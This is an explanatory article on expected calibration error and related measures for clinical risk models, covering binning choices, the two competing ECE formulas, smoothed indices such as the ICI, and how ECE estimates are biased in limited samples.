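# Expected calibration error for clinical risk models across patient visits

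## Clinical risk models, visits and calibration

A clinical risk model estimates the probability that a patient has or will develop a condition, or will have an event such as death within a year. Expected calibration error (ECE) is one way to measure whether those probabilities are right. It groups patients with similar predictions and averages the gap between predicted risk and observed event rate across the groups. ECE is common in machine learning, and researchers now also report it for clinical models, where a referral or an operation may depend on a single predicted risk.

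The models differ a good deal in their inputs. The Kidney Failure Risk Equation uses four variables, two of them from routine blood and urine tests, to estimate the risk that a patient with chronic kidney disease will develop kidney failure within two or five years. *Comparison of 1-year mortality predictions from vendor-supplied versus academic model* (Gensheimer, Lu and Ramchandran, 2025) compares a commercial product with a model for patients with metastatic cancer at Stanford. The cancer model uses 4,279 variables, including laboratory values, diagnosis codes and phrases from doctors' notes, to estimate survival probabilities for periods of up to five years.

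Clinical risk models are already part of routine care. ASTP (2025), the US government's health technology office, found that 71% of American hospitals reported using predictive AI in 2024, most often to predict inpatients' health trajectories or risks. In England, NHS North East London's *vCKD Referral criteria* (2026) list a five-year kidney failure risk above 5% as one reason to refer a patient to a specialist.

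### One patient, three visits

Many models run more than once for the same patient. The UK Kidney Association recommends calculating the kidney equation at least once a year, and more often in advanced disease. Stanford ran its cancer model every week for the patients due in clinic.

Maria, an invented patient, is 67 and has bowel cancer that has spread to her liver. At her visit in January, a model puts her risk of dying within one year at 20%. In April her blood tests are worse, and the model returns 35%. By July she has responded to treatment, and the model returns 15%. The same model produces all three predictions from Maria's growing history. *Multi-Omics and Digital Biomarkers for Dynamic Cardiometabolic Risk Prediction* makes the general point that a new prediction does not require refitting the model.

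Each visit is a landmark time, a moment at which the model makes a prediction from what is known so far. The prediction horizon is the year after that visit. Maria's 20% risk in January therefore covers the period up to the following January, and her 15% risk in July covers the period up to the following July. If she dies in March of the next year, her death falls outside the January prediction's horizon but counts as an event for the April and July predictions.

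*Dynamic Prognostic Models for Colorectal Cancer With Liver Metastases* follows two real patients through six examinations in their first year and gives a new prognosis at each one, based on the latest laboratory results. For one patient, the predicted chance of surviving without disease progression rose notably after the early visits.

Nobody can tell from Maria alone whether her predicted 20% risk of dying within the year was correct, because that risk is compatible with both death and survival. No one observes her true risk. The only available check is to collect many patients with predictions like hers and count how many of them died.

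### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is agreement between predicted risks and observed event rates. If a model is well calibrated, about 20% of patients with a predicted risk of 20% have the event. Discrimination is how well a model ranks patients with the event above those without it. Researchers usually measure it by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the event has a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUROC of 0.5 means the model ranks patients no better than chance, and 1 means it ranks them perfectly.

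A model can have good discrimination without good calibration, or the reverse. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) shows this with ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery how likely an ovarian tumour is to be malignant. Its AUROC in the paper's data was 0.91. If every predicted risk were divided by 100, a woman at 90% would drop to 0.9% and a woman at 30% to 0.3%, but the AUROC would still be 0.91 because the patients' ranking would not change. Doctors often recommend the more extensive operation when the risk is 10% or higher. After the division every risk would be below 1%, so if doctors followed the model, every patient with cancer would miss the operation she needs.

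Conversely, a model that predicts the overall event rate for every patient matches the outcomes on average but cannot rank patients by risk.

*A Vision Transformer for ECG-Based Detection of Left Ventricular Systolic Dysfunction* (Ozek, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) describes a neural network trained to detect a weakly pumping heart from an electrocardiogram. In 4,092 patients from three hospital sites not used in training, it reached an AUROC of 0.878. Its average predicted risk was 28.4%, though only 8.72% of the patients had the condition. The predictions were too high because the team had deliberately trained the network on extra copies of the rare positive cases and given those cases more weight, which helps it learn to recognise them but inflates the predicted risks. A simple correction, fitted on other patients, lowered the average to 8.6% without changing the AUROC.

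Miscalibration can change how many patients are treated, even when two models discriminate similarly. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, cite a validation of two British heart-risk models in two million patients. The models discriminated almost equally well, with an AUROC of 0.771 for QRISK2-2011 and 0.776 for NICE Framingham. But if treatment started at a ten-year risk of 20%, QRISK2 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 and NICE Framingham would select 206, because NICE Framingham overestimated risk.

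Some models output scores that can be mistaken for risks. Epic's End of Life Care Index, the commercial product in the Stanford comparison, returns a score from 0 to 100. Its vendor states that the score is not a calibrated prediction, so a score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk. Gensheimer and colleagues found that 38% of the 484 cancer patients who scored 45 or more died within a year, compared with 25% in the same band of the vendor's general population.

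Researchers check calibration much less often than discrimination. *Before Sepsis Strikes* (Alghoul, Alabid and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies of AI models for infections and related complications after abdominal surgery, and only nine reported an explicit analysis of calibration.

### The usual measures

The most informative check is a calibration plot, or reliability diagram, which shows predicted risk on the horizontal axis and observed event rate on the vertical axis. An analyst either sorts patients into groups, often ten of equal size, or fits a smooth curve through the individual outcomes. If the model is perfectly calibrated, the curve follows the diagonal. In a validation of ADNEX on 894 women, 434 of whom had cancer, the curve ran almost entirely above the diagonal, so the predicted risks were too low across almost the whole range.

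The ratio of observed to expected events (O:E) reduces this to one number. The expected number of events is the sum of all the predicted risks. For ADNEX the ratio was 1.23, so there were 23% more cancers than the model predicted.

The calibration intercept and slope come from a logistic regression of the outcomes on the predictions. It works on the logit scale, where a risk p becomes the logarithm of its odds, ln(p / (1 − p)):

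logit(observed risk) = a + b × logit(predicted risk)

To find the intercept, the analyst fixes b at 1 and estimates a. The ideal value is 0. Predicted risks are too low on average if the intercept is positive and too high if it is negative. ADNEX had an intercept of 0.81, which multiplies the odds by about 2.2 and corrects a predicted risk of 10% to 20%. The electrocardiogram model had an intercept of −2.01, which corrects a predicted risk of 50% to about 12%.

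To find the slope, the analyst estimates a and b together. The slope is b, and its ideal value is 1. A slope below 1 means the predicted risks are too extreme: too high for patients at high risk and too low for those at low risk. This is typical of overfitting, where a model has learned the noise in its development data. A slope above 1 means the predicted risks are not extreme enough. ADNEX had a slope of 0.93, which is about right. A model for coronary artery disease that Van Calster and colleagues discuss in the 2019 paper had a slope of 0.63. With a at 0, that slope corrects a predicted 90% to 80% and a predicted 10% to 20%.

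The Brier score is the mean squared difference between predicted risk and outcome, where the outcome is 1 for an event and 0 for none:

Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

A lower Brier score is better, but the score is hard to interpret without knowing the event rate. Hoessly (2025), in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, points out that even a model that returned every patient's true risk would not score 0. A patient whose true risk is 10% contributes 0.09 on average because the outcome is uncertain. A useful reference is the score from predicting the overall event rate for every patient, which is 0.09 when 10% of patients have the event and 0.25 when half do.

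The event rate is 8.72%, and predicting a risk of 8.72% for every patient would score 0.080, the reference value for the electrocardiogram model. Before correction, the model scored 0.121, which is worse than the reference value despite the model's good AUROC. After correction, it scored 0.061.

A model can have a low Brier score and still be poorly calibrated, because the score mixes discrimination with calibration and depends heavily on the patients. In one of Hoessly's simulated populations, a model that overstated every risk by ten percentage points had a median score of 0.064. In another, where true risks were spread evenly between 0 and 1, a model that predicted every risk exactly scored 0.167. *A hierarchical machine learning model for predicting self-harm and suicidal behaviour* compares four models for hospital patients with schizophrenia. The model in its title had the second-best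 Brier score (0.141) but the worst ECE (0.118). Its calibration slope was 2.69, which means its predicted risks varied far too little between patients. The models' confidence intervals overlap, so their order might change with more patients.

### Four levels of calibration

These measures do not all test the same thing, so a model can pass one and fail another. In *A calibration hierarchy for risk models was defined* (2016), Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues divided the meanings of "well calibrated" into four increasingly strict levels.

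| Level | What must hold | Usual check |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | The average predicted risk equals the overall event rate | O:E ratio or calibration intercept |
| Weak | In addition, risks are on average neither too extreme nor too modest | Calibration intercept and slope |
| Moderate | Among patients with the same predicted risk, the event rate equals that risk | Calibration plot, ECE |
| Strong | The event rate equals the predicted risk for every combination of predictor values | Rarely possible |

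Mean calibration is easy to achieve, since even a model that gives everyone the same risk can have it. Weak calibration is harder to achieve on new patients, but it is assessed only by an intercept and a slope, which cannot describe a curved relationship between predicted and observed risk. Van Calster and colleagues simulated 10,000 patients whose risk depended on the logarithm of a blood marker, then fitted a model that used the marker without the logarithm. On those same patients, the intercept was exactly 0 and the slope exactly 1, as the fitting method guarantees, but the smoothed calibration curve still deviated from the diagonal.

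Moderate calibration is what most people mean by "calibration", and it is the level ECE addresses. A model with continuous inputs such as age or blood pressure may give nearly every patient a slightly different risk, so one can seldom count events among patients with exactly the same prediction. ECE therefore puts patients with similar predicted risks into bins, while the integrated calibration index (ICI) uses a smoothed curve. Both are approximations, and *Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none* (2026) argues that one can typically never conclude from data that moderate calibration holds.

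Strong calibration is stricter still, requiring the predicted risk to match the event rate for every combination of predictor values. Suppose that 200 patients all have a predicted risk of 20%, but the true risk is 10% for the younger half and 30% for the older half. About 40 of them will have the event, so the model is moderately calibrated at that risk, even though its prediction is wrong for every patient. A strongly calibrated model would separate the two halves. Van Calster and colleagues call this level utopian. Even four predictors with three values each make 81 combinations, and with 100 patients, many combinations contain a single person, whose event rate can only be 0 or 1. In their simulations, the combinations still did not lie on the diagonal of the calibration plot with 10,000 patients to develop the model and 10,000 to test it, and did so only with ten million of each.

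They recommend aiming for moderate calibration because, as they prove, it guarantees that decisions based on the model are, on average, no worse than treating everyone or treating no one. Weak calibration does not guarantee this. The guarantee applies to the population as a whole, so a moderately calibrated model can still do harm in a subgroup.

Even the lower levels of calibration are hard to reach. Ebrahim (2026), in *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction*, used simulated patients with known true risks and set numerical limits for each level. Weak calibration required an average predicted risk within one percentage point of the true average, with a tighter limit for rare events, and an intercept and slope within 0.1 of their ideal values. When trained on 3,000 patients, a form of logistic regression and two of three newer neural networks met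 these limits in 63% to 83% of samples if 10% or 30% of patients had the event, but in only 35% to 50% if 3% did.

### From one visit to every visit

The four levels describe a set of predictions and the outcomes that followed, without reference to time. That may be enough for a model that runs once per patient. But Maria has three predictions from three dates, each based on more history than the last, and a model that is calibrated at the first date may not be calibrated at the third. In *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026), for example, a cardiovascular model began to overpredict as the prediction date moved further from the start of follow-up. The error was not large, but it grew with time, which fits a long decline in cardiovascular disease in British primary care.

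A single number may also be insufficient for judging calibration. The published version of the ADNEX paper, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), lists the calibration plot, but not ECE, as essential to report. One reason is that a plot shows which risks a model overestimates and which it underestimates, while ECE averages the absolute gaps between predicted and observed risk and so loses their direction. ECE is still attractive because it is one number that is easy to compare and to recalculate at each visit. The question is whether a low ECE justifies relying on a model's risk estimates at every visit.

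## How expected calibration error is defined and calculated

ECE measures how far a model is, on average, from moderate calibration. In slightly different notation, *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) gives the ideal quantity as

ECE = E[ |P(Y = 1 | Z) − Z| ]

Z is the predicted risk of a randomly chosen patient, and Y is 1 if that patient has the event and 0 if not. P(Y = 1 | Z) is the event rate among patients whose predicted risk is Z. The vertical bars give the absolute difference, and E averages it over patients, so common predictions count for more than rare ones. Suppose half of all patients have a predicted risk of 10% and an event rate of 13%, and the other half have a predicted risk of 40% and an event rate of 35%. The ideal ECE is the average of 0.03 and 0.05, or 0.04.

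Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) point out in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that no finite sample is enough to calculate this formula when predictions are continuous. Suppose an analyst put each patient in a separate group. A patient whose true and predicted risks are both 20% would show a gap of 0.2 if she stayed well and 0.8 if she had the event. The average gap would be 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32, so even a perfect model would look badly calibrated. Binning reduces this problem but only approximates the ideal quantity.

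### The binned formula and its forerunners

The binned formula comes from Pakdaman Naeini, Cooper and Hauskrecht (2015), in *Obtaining Well Calibrated Probabilities Using Bayesian Binning*. They had developed a recalibration method and needed a way to score it. They sorted the predictions, divided them into ten bins and calculated

ECE = Σ P(i) × |oᵢ − eᵢ|

where oᵢ is the event rate in bin i, eᵢ is the mean predicted risk in that bin, and P(i) is the share of all patients who fall into it. They also defined the maximum calibration error (MCE), which is the largest single gap |oᵢ − eᵢ|.

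In one simulation by Pakdaman Naeini and colleagues, a support vector machine (a classifier whose raw scores are not probabilities) had an AUROC of 1.00 but an ECE of 0.14 and an MCE of 0.35. Their method reduced the ECE to 0.00 and the MCE to 0.03, and the AUROC stayed at 1.00.

The word "expected" is a little misleading. In *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, Lane (2025) notes that several authors prefer "estimated" or "empirical" because the binned number is not a true expectation.

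ECE condenses a reliability diagram into one number, based on the vertical distance between each point and the diagonal. Meteorologists were comparing forecast probabilities with outcomes decades before ECE was named. Murphy and Winkler (1977), in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, described American programmes in which forecasters gave probabilities for rain and temperature, and concluded that forecasters could do this reliably. Bröcker and Smith (2006), in *Increasing the Reliability of Reliability Diagrams*, wrote that different ways of binning had long made the diagrams hard to interpret.

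Medical statisticians had a binned comparison of their own, the Hosmer-Lemeshow test, which David Hosmer and Stanley Lemeshow published in 1980. It sorts patients by predicted risk into groups, usually ten, and adds up a scaled squared difference between observed and expected events:

H = Σ (Oᵢ − Eᵢ)² / (nᵢ × eᵢ × (1 − eᵢ))

Oᵢ and Eᵢ are the observed and expected numbers of events in group i, and nᵢ is the number of patients in that group. The analyst compares H with a chi-squared distribution to get a p-value, the probability of a value of H at least this large if the model were well calibrated.

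### A worked example

Suppose a model's predictions for 1,000 patients fall into three bins.

| Patients | Mean predicted risk | Event rate | Gap | Share of patients | Share × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.6 | 0.006 |
| 300 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.3 | 0.030 |
| 100 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.1 | 0.015 |

The last column adds up to an ECE of 0.051, an average gap of 5.1 percentage points. The MCE is 0.15.

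Counting events gives the same answer. The model predicts 30, 60 and 60 events in the three bins, and the patients have 24, 90 and 45. The differences of 6, 30 and 15 add up to 51, and dividing by 1,000 patients gives 0.051. More than half of the error comes from the middle bin. Its gap is smaller than the top bin's, but it holds three times as many patients.

ECE depends on where the bin boundaries are set. Merging the upper two bins would create one bin of 400 patients with a mean predicted risk of 0.30 and an event rate of 0.3375, and ECE would fall to 0.021. With all 1,000 patients in one bin, ECE would be 0.009, because the model predicts 150 events and 159 occur. Merging bins never raises ECE, and it lowers ECE whenever the model overestimates risk in one of the merged bins and underestimates it in another. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* points out that the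 same cancellation can occur among patients within a single bin, where ECE does not reveal it.

The Hosmer-Lemeshow statistic for these three bins is about 29.4, far more than chance would explain. With ten times as many patients and the same rates, it would be about 294, but ECE would still be 0.051. The test measures the strength of the evidence that a model is miscalibrated, while ECE estimates the size of the miscalibration. (ECE has its own problem with sample size, since chance alone creates gaps when bins hold few patients.)

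Lane treats ECE and MCE as members of one family of measures that differ in how much weight they give to large gaps. ECE averages the gaps. The root-mean-square calibration error, 0.073 in this example, is the square root of the average squared gap. At the extreme, MCE counts only the largest gap. Guo and colleagues suggest MCE for high-risk applications, where the worst error may matter more than the average. But the largest gap often comes from a bin with few patients, and Lane warns that MCE is then very sensitive to where the bins are placed.

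All of these measures use absolute gaps, so they can be small for rare events even when the relative error is large. Lane gives the example of a predicted probability of 0.001 where the true rate is 0.01. The prediction is too low by a factor of ten, but the gap is only 0.009.

### Two formulas with the same name

Many machine learning papers use a different formula and also call it ECE. Guo and colleagues studied neural networks that sort images and documents into categories, such as the 100 categories of a standard image collection. For each item, they took the category with the highest probability as the predicted label, and called that probability the confidence. They then compared mean confidence with accuracy, the share of predicted labels that were correct:

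ECE = Σ (nᵢ / n) × |accuracyᵢ − confidenceᵢ|

Guo and colleagues found that modern neural networks were poorly calibrated. A 110-layer network was much more confident than it was accurate, while the confidence of a five-layer network designed in 1998 roughly matched its accuracy. The paper prompted much more research. Lane estimates that researchers have proposed about ten new calibration metrics a year since then, and counts 82 major ones. *Beyond ECE* (2026) calls the confidence formula the "classical" definition, but Pakdaman Naeini and colleagues compared event rates with predicted probabilities two years before Guo and colleagues published that formula.

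A clinical risk model for a single event has two possible labels, "event" and "no event". If the predicted label is the more likely one, Maria's 20% risk in January becomes "no event" with a confidence of 80%. A patient with an 80% risk gets "event", also with a confidence of 80%, so the confidence formula puts both patients in the same bin even though their risks are very different.

This can hide a serious error. Suppose that a model gives 500 patients a risk of 0.20 and another 500 a risk of 0.80.

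| | Predicted risk 0.20 | Predicted risk 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 500 | 500 |
| Event rate | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| Predicted label | No event | Event |
| Confidence | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Accuracy | 0.70 | 0.90 |

Predicted risk differs from the event rate by 0.10 in both groups, so ECE based on event rates is 0.10. With the confidence formula, all 1,000 patients fall in one bin with a mean confidence of 0.80. The model classifies 350 patients correctly in one group and 450 in the other, for an accuracy of 0.80. ECE is therefore 0, even though the predicted risks add up to 500 events and 600 occurred.

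The errors cancel because a risk that is too low makes the model overconfident when it predicts "no event" and underconfident when it predicts "event". If the bins are symmetric around 50%, the confidence formula never gives a higher ECE than the event-rate formula, and it may give a much lower one. The two formulas give the same ECE if no risk is above 50%, as is common for rare events. Both also give 0.051 in the earlier three-bin example if every patient has the mean risk of their bin.

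Some clinical papers use the confidence formula. Khan and Tabassum (2025), in *An Explainable and Fair AI Tool for PCOS Risk Assessment*, trained models to detect polycystic ovary syndrome, a hormonal disorder, on 541 records from ten hospitals in Kerala, India. Their ECE formula counts how often the predicted class is correct, and the lowest value they report is 0.0541. But their prototype shows the user a predicted probability of having the syndrome. Checking that probability requires comparing it with the share of women who have the syndrome, which their formula does not do.

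*A deep learning ECG model for identification and localization* also defines confidence as the highest predicted probability, across several diagnoses. With more than two classes, the confidence formula usefully compares this probability with how often the model's first choice is right, but it leaves out the probabilities of all the other diagnoses, including any that a doctor may want to rule out. Class-wise ECE, which Lane also describes, includes them by applying the event-rate formula to each diagnosis separately and averaging the results.

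A paper's terminology doesn't reliably show which ECE formula it uses. *Can we trust our models?* (2026) writes ECE as a gap between accuracy and confidence, but defines "accuracy" as the share of positive cases, so it uses the event-rate formula. *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support*, which describes a system that predicts deterioration in hospital patients, compares predicted risks with event rates in one sentence and defines ECE by accuracy and confidence in the next. *An Entropic Metric for Measuring Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2025) is clearer. For a binary outcome, it uses the probability of the positive class and the proportion of positives. The simplest check is whether the formula counts events or correct labels in each bin.

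### Equal-width and equal-count bins

Equal-width bins divide the scale from 0 to 1 into intervals of the same length, such as 0–0.1 and 0.1–0.2. Equal-count bins each hold the same number of patients. Lane describes equal-width bins as the standard choice for ECE, usually with 10, 15 or 20 bins.

Equal-width bins work poorly when most predicted risks are low, as they are for many clinical events. Suppose 500 patients have a predicted risk of 2% and an event rate of 4%, and another 500 have a predicted risk of 8% and an event rate of 6%. All of them fall into the 0–10% bin, where the mean predicted risk and the event rate are both 5%, so ECE is 0. Equal-count bins would separate the two groups and give an ECE of 0.02, which is still small even though half of the patients have twice their predicted risk.

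Bins at the other end of the scale may be nearly or completely empty. *Domain-generalizable oral cancer classification* uses 15 equal-count bins for this reason. It also reports the calibration intercept and slope, which are calculated without bins.

Equal-count bins have the opposite weakness, because the few patients at high risk may all end up in one very wide bin. With 1,000 patients in ten bins, the top bin holds the 100 with the highest predictions. Suppose 80 of them have a predicted risk of 20% and an event rate of 30%, and the other 20 have a predicted risk of 80% and an event rate of 40%. The mean predicted risk and the event rate for all 100 are both 32%, so the bin adds nothing to ECE. Equal-width bins would reveal gaps of 10 and 40 percentage points.

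Guo and colleagues place a prediction of exactly 20% in the 10–20% bin, while the hospital deterioration system places it in the 20–30% bin. This difference can change the result if a model rounds its risks. Some analysts also plot a bin at its midpoint instead of its mean predicted risk. If the mean predicted risk and event rate in the 0–10% bin are both 2%, plotting the bin at 5% creates a false gap of three percentage points.

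Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2021), in *Stable reliability diagrams for probabilistic classifiers*, show how much the number of bins can matter. They plotted 92 daily rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, in 9, 10 and 11 equal-width bins and got three very different diagrams. Equal-count bins were often unstable too, typically because many forecasts had the same value at the edge of a bin. Their algorithm instead chooses the bins from the data. It finds the event rates that best fit the outcomes without letting the rate fall as the prediction rises, then groups predictions with the same fitted rate into one bin.

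### Smoothed relatives of ECE

Another solution is to replace the bins with a smooth curve. Austin and Steyerberg (2019), in *The Integrated Calibration Index (ICI) and related metrics*, start from a calibration plot and usually draw its curve with loess, a method that estimates the event rate at each predicted risk mainly from patients with similar predictions. Each patient then has a predicted risk pᵢ and a smoothed observed risk cᵢ, the height of the curve at pᵢ. The ICI is the average absolute difference between them:

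ICI = (1/n) × Σ |pᵢ − cᵢ|

The ICI does not use bins, so a small change in one patient's prediction cannot move that patient into another bin and abruptly change the result. It still depends on how the analyst smooths the curve.

Austin and Steyerberg also define E50 and E90, the median and the 90th percentile of the same differences, and compare them with an older measure, Emax, the largest difference. They calculated all four for models that predicted death within 30 days of hospital admission for a heart attack. They trained the models on 9,298 patients and tested them on 6,932 patients from a later period.

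| Model | ICI | E50 | E90 | Emax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, straight-line effects | 0.014 | 0.007 | 0.023 | 0.238 |
| Logistic regression, curved effects | 0.013 | 0.006 | 0.024 | 0.227 |
| Random forest | 0.027 | 0.024 | 0.063 | 0.066 |
| Boosted regression trees | 0.021 | 0.019 | 0.039 | 0.182 |

The random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, has the best Emax but the worst ICI. The two measures can rank models differently because Emax may come from a range of predictions with very few patients. Emax is also less certain, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.054 to 0.239 for the random forest. Austin and Steyerberg concluded that the four models were comparable on Emax, but the two logistic regressions were better calibrated than the tree-based models on ICI and E50.

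*Graphical calibration curves and the integrated calibration index (ICI)* extends the ICI to the risk of an event within a set time when another event, such as death from a different cause, could happen first.

The manual for *Package 'pmcalibration'* defines the estimated calibration index (ECI) as the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the smoothed curve. Squaring the differences, instead of taking their absolute values, gives large errors more weight. *Sample size calculation to externally validate scoring systems* puts the index on a scale from 0 to 100 and cautions that a low value does not guarantee good calibration, citing poorly calibrated models with an ECI of only 1.67. If the scale is the mean squared difference multiplied by 100, then 1.67 corresponds to a root-mean-square gap of about 13 percentage points, which is not small for a clinical risk.

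The names of these measures overlap in practice. *Using tree-based ensemble methods to produce a population-based mortality risk score*, a study from Ontario, found smoothing too slow to compute, so it grouped the predictions into 100 bins and averaged the absolute gaps between predicted and observed risk, weighted by bin size. The paper describes the result as equivalent to the ICI, but the formula is the one for ECE.

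### The same risk for everyone

A model can have a perfect ECE without distinguishing between patients. In the three-bin example, 159 of the 1,000 patients had the event. If a model gave every patient a risk of 15.9%, all of them would fall into one bin with an event rate of 15.9%, and ECE would be 0. This model would have an AUROC of 0.5. On new patients, its ECE would equal the difference between their event rate and 15.9%, which might still be very small. The original model had a worse ECE of 0.051, but it separated patients with an event rate of 4% from patients with an event rate of 45%.

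A low ECE therefore has little value without a measure of discrimination. Nagarajan and Venkatapathy (2026), in *MIRROR*, recommend comparing a model's results with those of a predictor that ignores the patient. Their chest X-ray model looks for 14 findings. Its Brier score of 0.045 is only slightly better than the 0.047 obtained by always predicting how common each finding is. At a 50% threshold, the model did not report 11 of the 14 findings in any of 12,000 test images, although it ranked images better than chance for all 14. A good model can beat the constant predictor on the Brier score, but not on ECE when that predictor's ECE is already 0.

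*A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) argues that predicting the average event rate for everyone gives a lower error than honest predictions on every previously known calibration measure. In one example, always predicting 50% gives an expected ECE that approaches 0 as the number of cases grows, while reporting the true probability of every event gives an ECE of at least one third.

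## Estimating the error from a limited number of patients

A study's reported ECE is an estimate of the model's true ECE and can be too high or too low. Chance variation in patients' outcomes pushes the estimate up (sampling bias), and averaging within bins can push it down (binning bias). A change that reduces one bias often increases the other.

### Why a perfect model has a positive ECE

Suppose 100 patients each have a true risk of 10%, and a model correctly predicts 10% for each. The expected number of events is ten, but exactly ten occur only about 13% of the time. If eight patients have the event, the gap between the predicted risk and the observed rate is 0.02, and if 13 do, it is 0.03. Over many such samples, the positive and negative gaps would average out to zero. But ECE uses the absolute value of each gap, so even a perfect model gets a positive score on average.

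The size of the effect follows from the binomial distribution. If n patients each have a true risk p, their event rate varies around p with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). Unless events are very few, the rate roughly follows a normal distribution, whose average absolute distance from its mean is √(2/π), or about 0.80, times the standard deviation. Multiplying the two gives the average gap in a perfectly calibrated bin:

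floor ≈ √(2p(1 − p) / (πn))

With p = 0.1 and n = 100, the standard deviation is 0.030 and the floor is 0.024.

| True risk | 25 patients in the bin | 100 patients | 400 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.022 | 0.011 | 0.006 |
| 10% | 0.048 | 0.024 | 0.012 |
| 30% | 0.073 | 0.037 | 0.018 |
| 50% | 0.080 | 0.040 | 0.020 |

ECE averages the absolute gaps between predicted and observed risk over the bins, weighted by the number of patients in each. If a perfectly calibrated model is tested on 1,000 patients with risks near 10%, in ten equal-count bins, its ECE will be about 0.024 on average because of sampling error. Halving that requires four times as many patients. At later visits, when fewer patients remain, sampling error increases the expected ECE even if the model is no worse.

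Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2022) demonstrated the effect by simulation in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*. They took the distribution of confidence scores from a real image classifier and generated outcomes using those scores as the true probabilities, so the true calibration error was zero. With 200 cases and 15 equal-width bins, the measured error was still systematically large across a million simulations.

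They also found that the bias is worst for perfectly calibrated models. Suppose the 100 patients with a true risk of 10% had a predicted risk of 15%. Chance would move the measured gap above or below 0.05 but would seldom change its sign, so most of the variation would cancel and the measured gap would average 0.051. It would average 0.029 if the true gap were 0.02 and 0.024 if the true gap were 0, so with this many patients ECE can barely distinguish a perfectly calibrated model from one that is off by two percentage points.

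### Errors that bins hide

Opposite errors within a bin cancel, so the binned error can be far below the true error. Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, showed that for any set of bins, there is a population in which the binned error is 0 but the true error is at least 0.49. In every bin of that population, the model's predictions are far too low for half the cases and far too high for the other half.

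If ECE is calculated from squared gaps, binning misses some of the error whenever the errors in a bin vary in size, even if they all have the same direction.

Kumar and colleagues looked for hidden calibration error in a network that classifies photographs. They recalibrated it on 20,000 images and measured its calibration on 25,000 others. With 15 bins the error appeared to be about 0.02, but using finer bins, they concluded that it was at least twice as high. Finer bins also add more chance error, so a rise like this is good evidence of hidden miscalibration only if each bin still holds many cases.

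### Choosing the number of bins

Using fewer bins reduces the error that arises from chance alone, but more opposite errors could cancel within each bin. For 1,000 patients with risks near 10%, a perfectly calibrated model would have an average estimated error of 0.017 with five equal-count bins, 0.024 with ten, 0.034 with 20 and 0.054 with 50.

In their simulations, Roelofs and colleagues found that the number of bins that minimised the bias grew with the sample size. But this number also depends on the true calibration curve, which the analyst is trying to estimate.

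If the number of bins grows in proportion to the number of patients, the bias does not shrink as the study gets larger. Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, studied squared ECE, the average of the squared gaps. They showed that for a perfectly calibrated model whose predictions are spread evenly from 0 to 1, K equal-width bins and n cases give an average squared ECE of about K/(6n). With ten bins and 1,000 patients, that is 0.0017, the square of a gap of 0.041. With 20 patients per bin, K/n is fixed, so the bias stays at 0.0083, the square of a gap of 0.09, at any study size. They cite a proposal to increase the number of bins with the cube root of the sample size instead, for example from ten bins for 1,000 patients to 20 for 8,000.

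Roelofs and colleagues use the data to choose the number of bins. Their "sweep" method starts with two equal-count bins and adds one at a time as long as the event rate never falls from one bin to the next. In a sensible model, patients with higher predicted risks should have more events, so a fall is probably due to chance. They tested the method on ten image classifiers by using it to choose among three recalibration methods for each. The sweep estimate led to the same choice of recalibration method as their best estimate of the true error for seven classifiers, while the standard ECE did so for only three. They also found that equal-count bins gave less bias than equal-width bins.

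### Subtracting the chance error

Another remedy is to estimate how much of each gap is due to chance and subtract it. This debiased estimator comes from meteorology, and Kumar and colleagues analysed it for machine learning. It uses squared gaps because they have a convenient property: the average squared gap in a bin equals the true squared gap plus the variance of the event rate. For each bin, the analyst therefore calculates

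(oᵢ − eᵢ)² − oᵢ(1 − oᵢ) / (nᵢ − 1)

where oᵢ is the event rate, eᵢ the mean predicted risk and nᵢ the number of patients. The estimate is the average of these values, weighted by bin size.

Suppose a bin has 100 patients with a mean predicted risk of 10%, and 20 of them have the event. The squared gap is 0.0100 and the estimated variance is 0.20 × 0.80 / 99, or 0.0016. Subtracting the variance leaves 0.0084, the square of a gap of 0.092. If 13 patients had the event, the result would be slightly negative (0.0009 − 0.0011). The analyst keeps the negative value because it offsets bins in which chance made the gap too large. The analyst reports 0 only if the final average is negative.

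The method needs fewer patients than the ordinary estimate because errors in different bins now partly cancel. Kumar and colleagues proved that the number of patients needed for a given accuracy grows with the square root of the number of bins, rather than in direct proportion to it. Going from ten bins to 40 therefore takes about twice as many patients instead of four times as many.

The correction addresses only sampling bias, so it does not reveal errors that cancel within a bin. It also estimates the mean squared calibration error, so taking the square root gives the root-mean-square calibration error, not ECE.

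### Smoothing with kernels

Kernel methods, like the loess curve used for the ICI, estimate the event rate at each predicted risk mainly from patients with similar predictions. The bandwidth controls how quickly a patient's influence on the estimate falls as their prediction gets further from that risk, with the same trade-off as bin width. A narrow bandwidth makes the estimate more sensitive to chance variation, while a wide one averages across risks at which the model errs in opposite directions.

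KDE-ECE estimates the event rate at each patient's predicted risk from the other patients' outcomes, then averages the absolute differences between the predicted risks and these rates. Leaving out the patient's own outcome keeps it from affecting the rate that their prediction is compared with. But chance variation in the other patients' outcomes still creates differences, and taking absolute values makes them all positive, so they can't cancel in the average.

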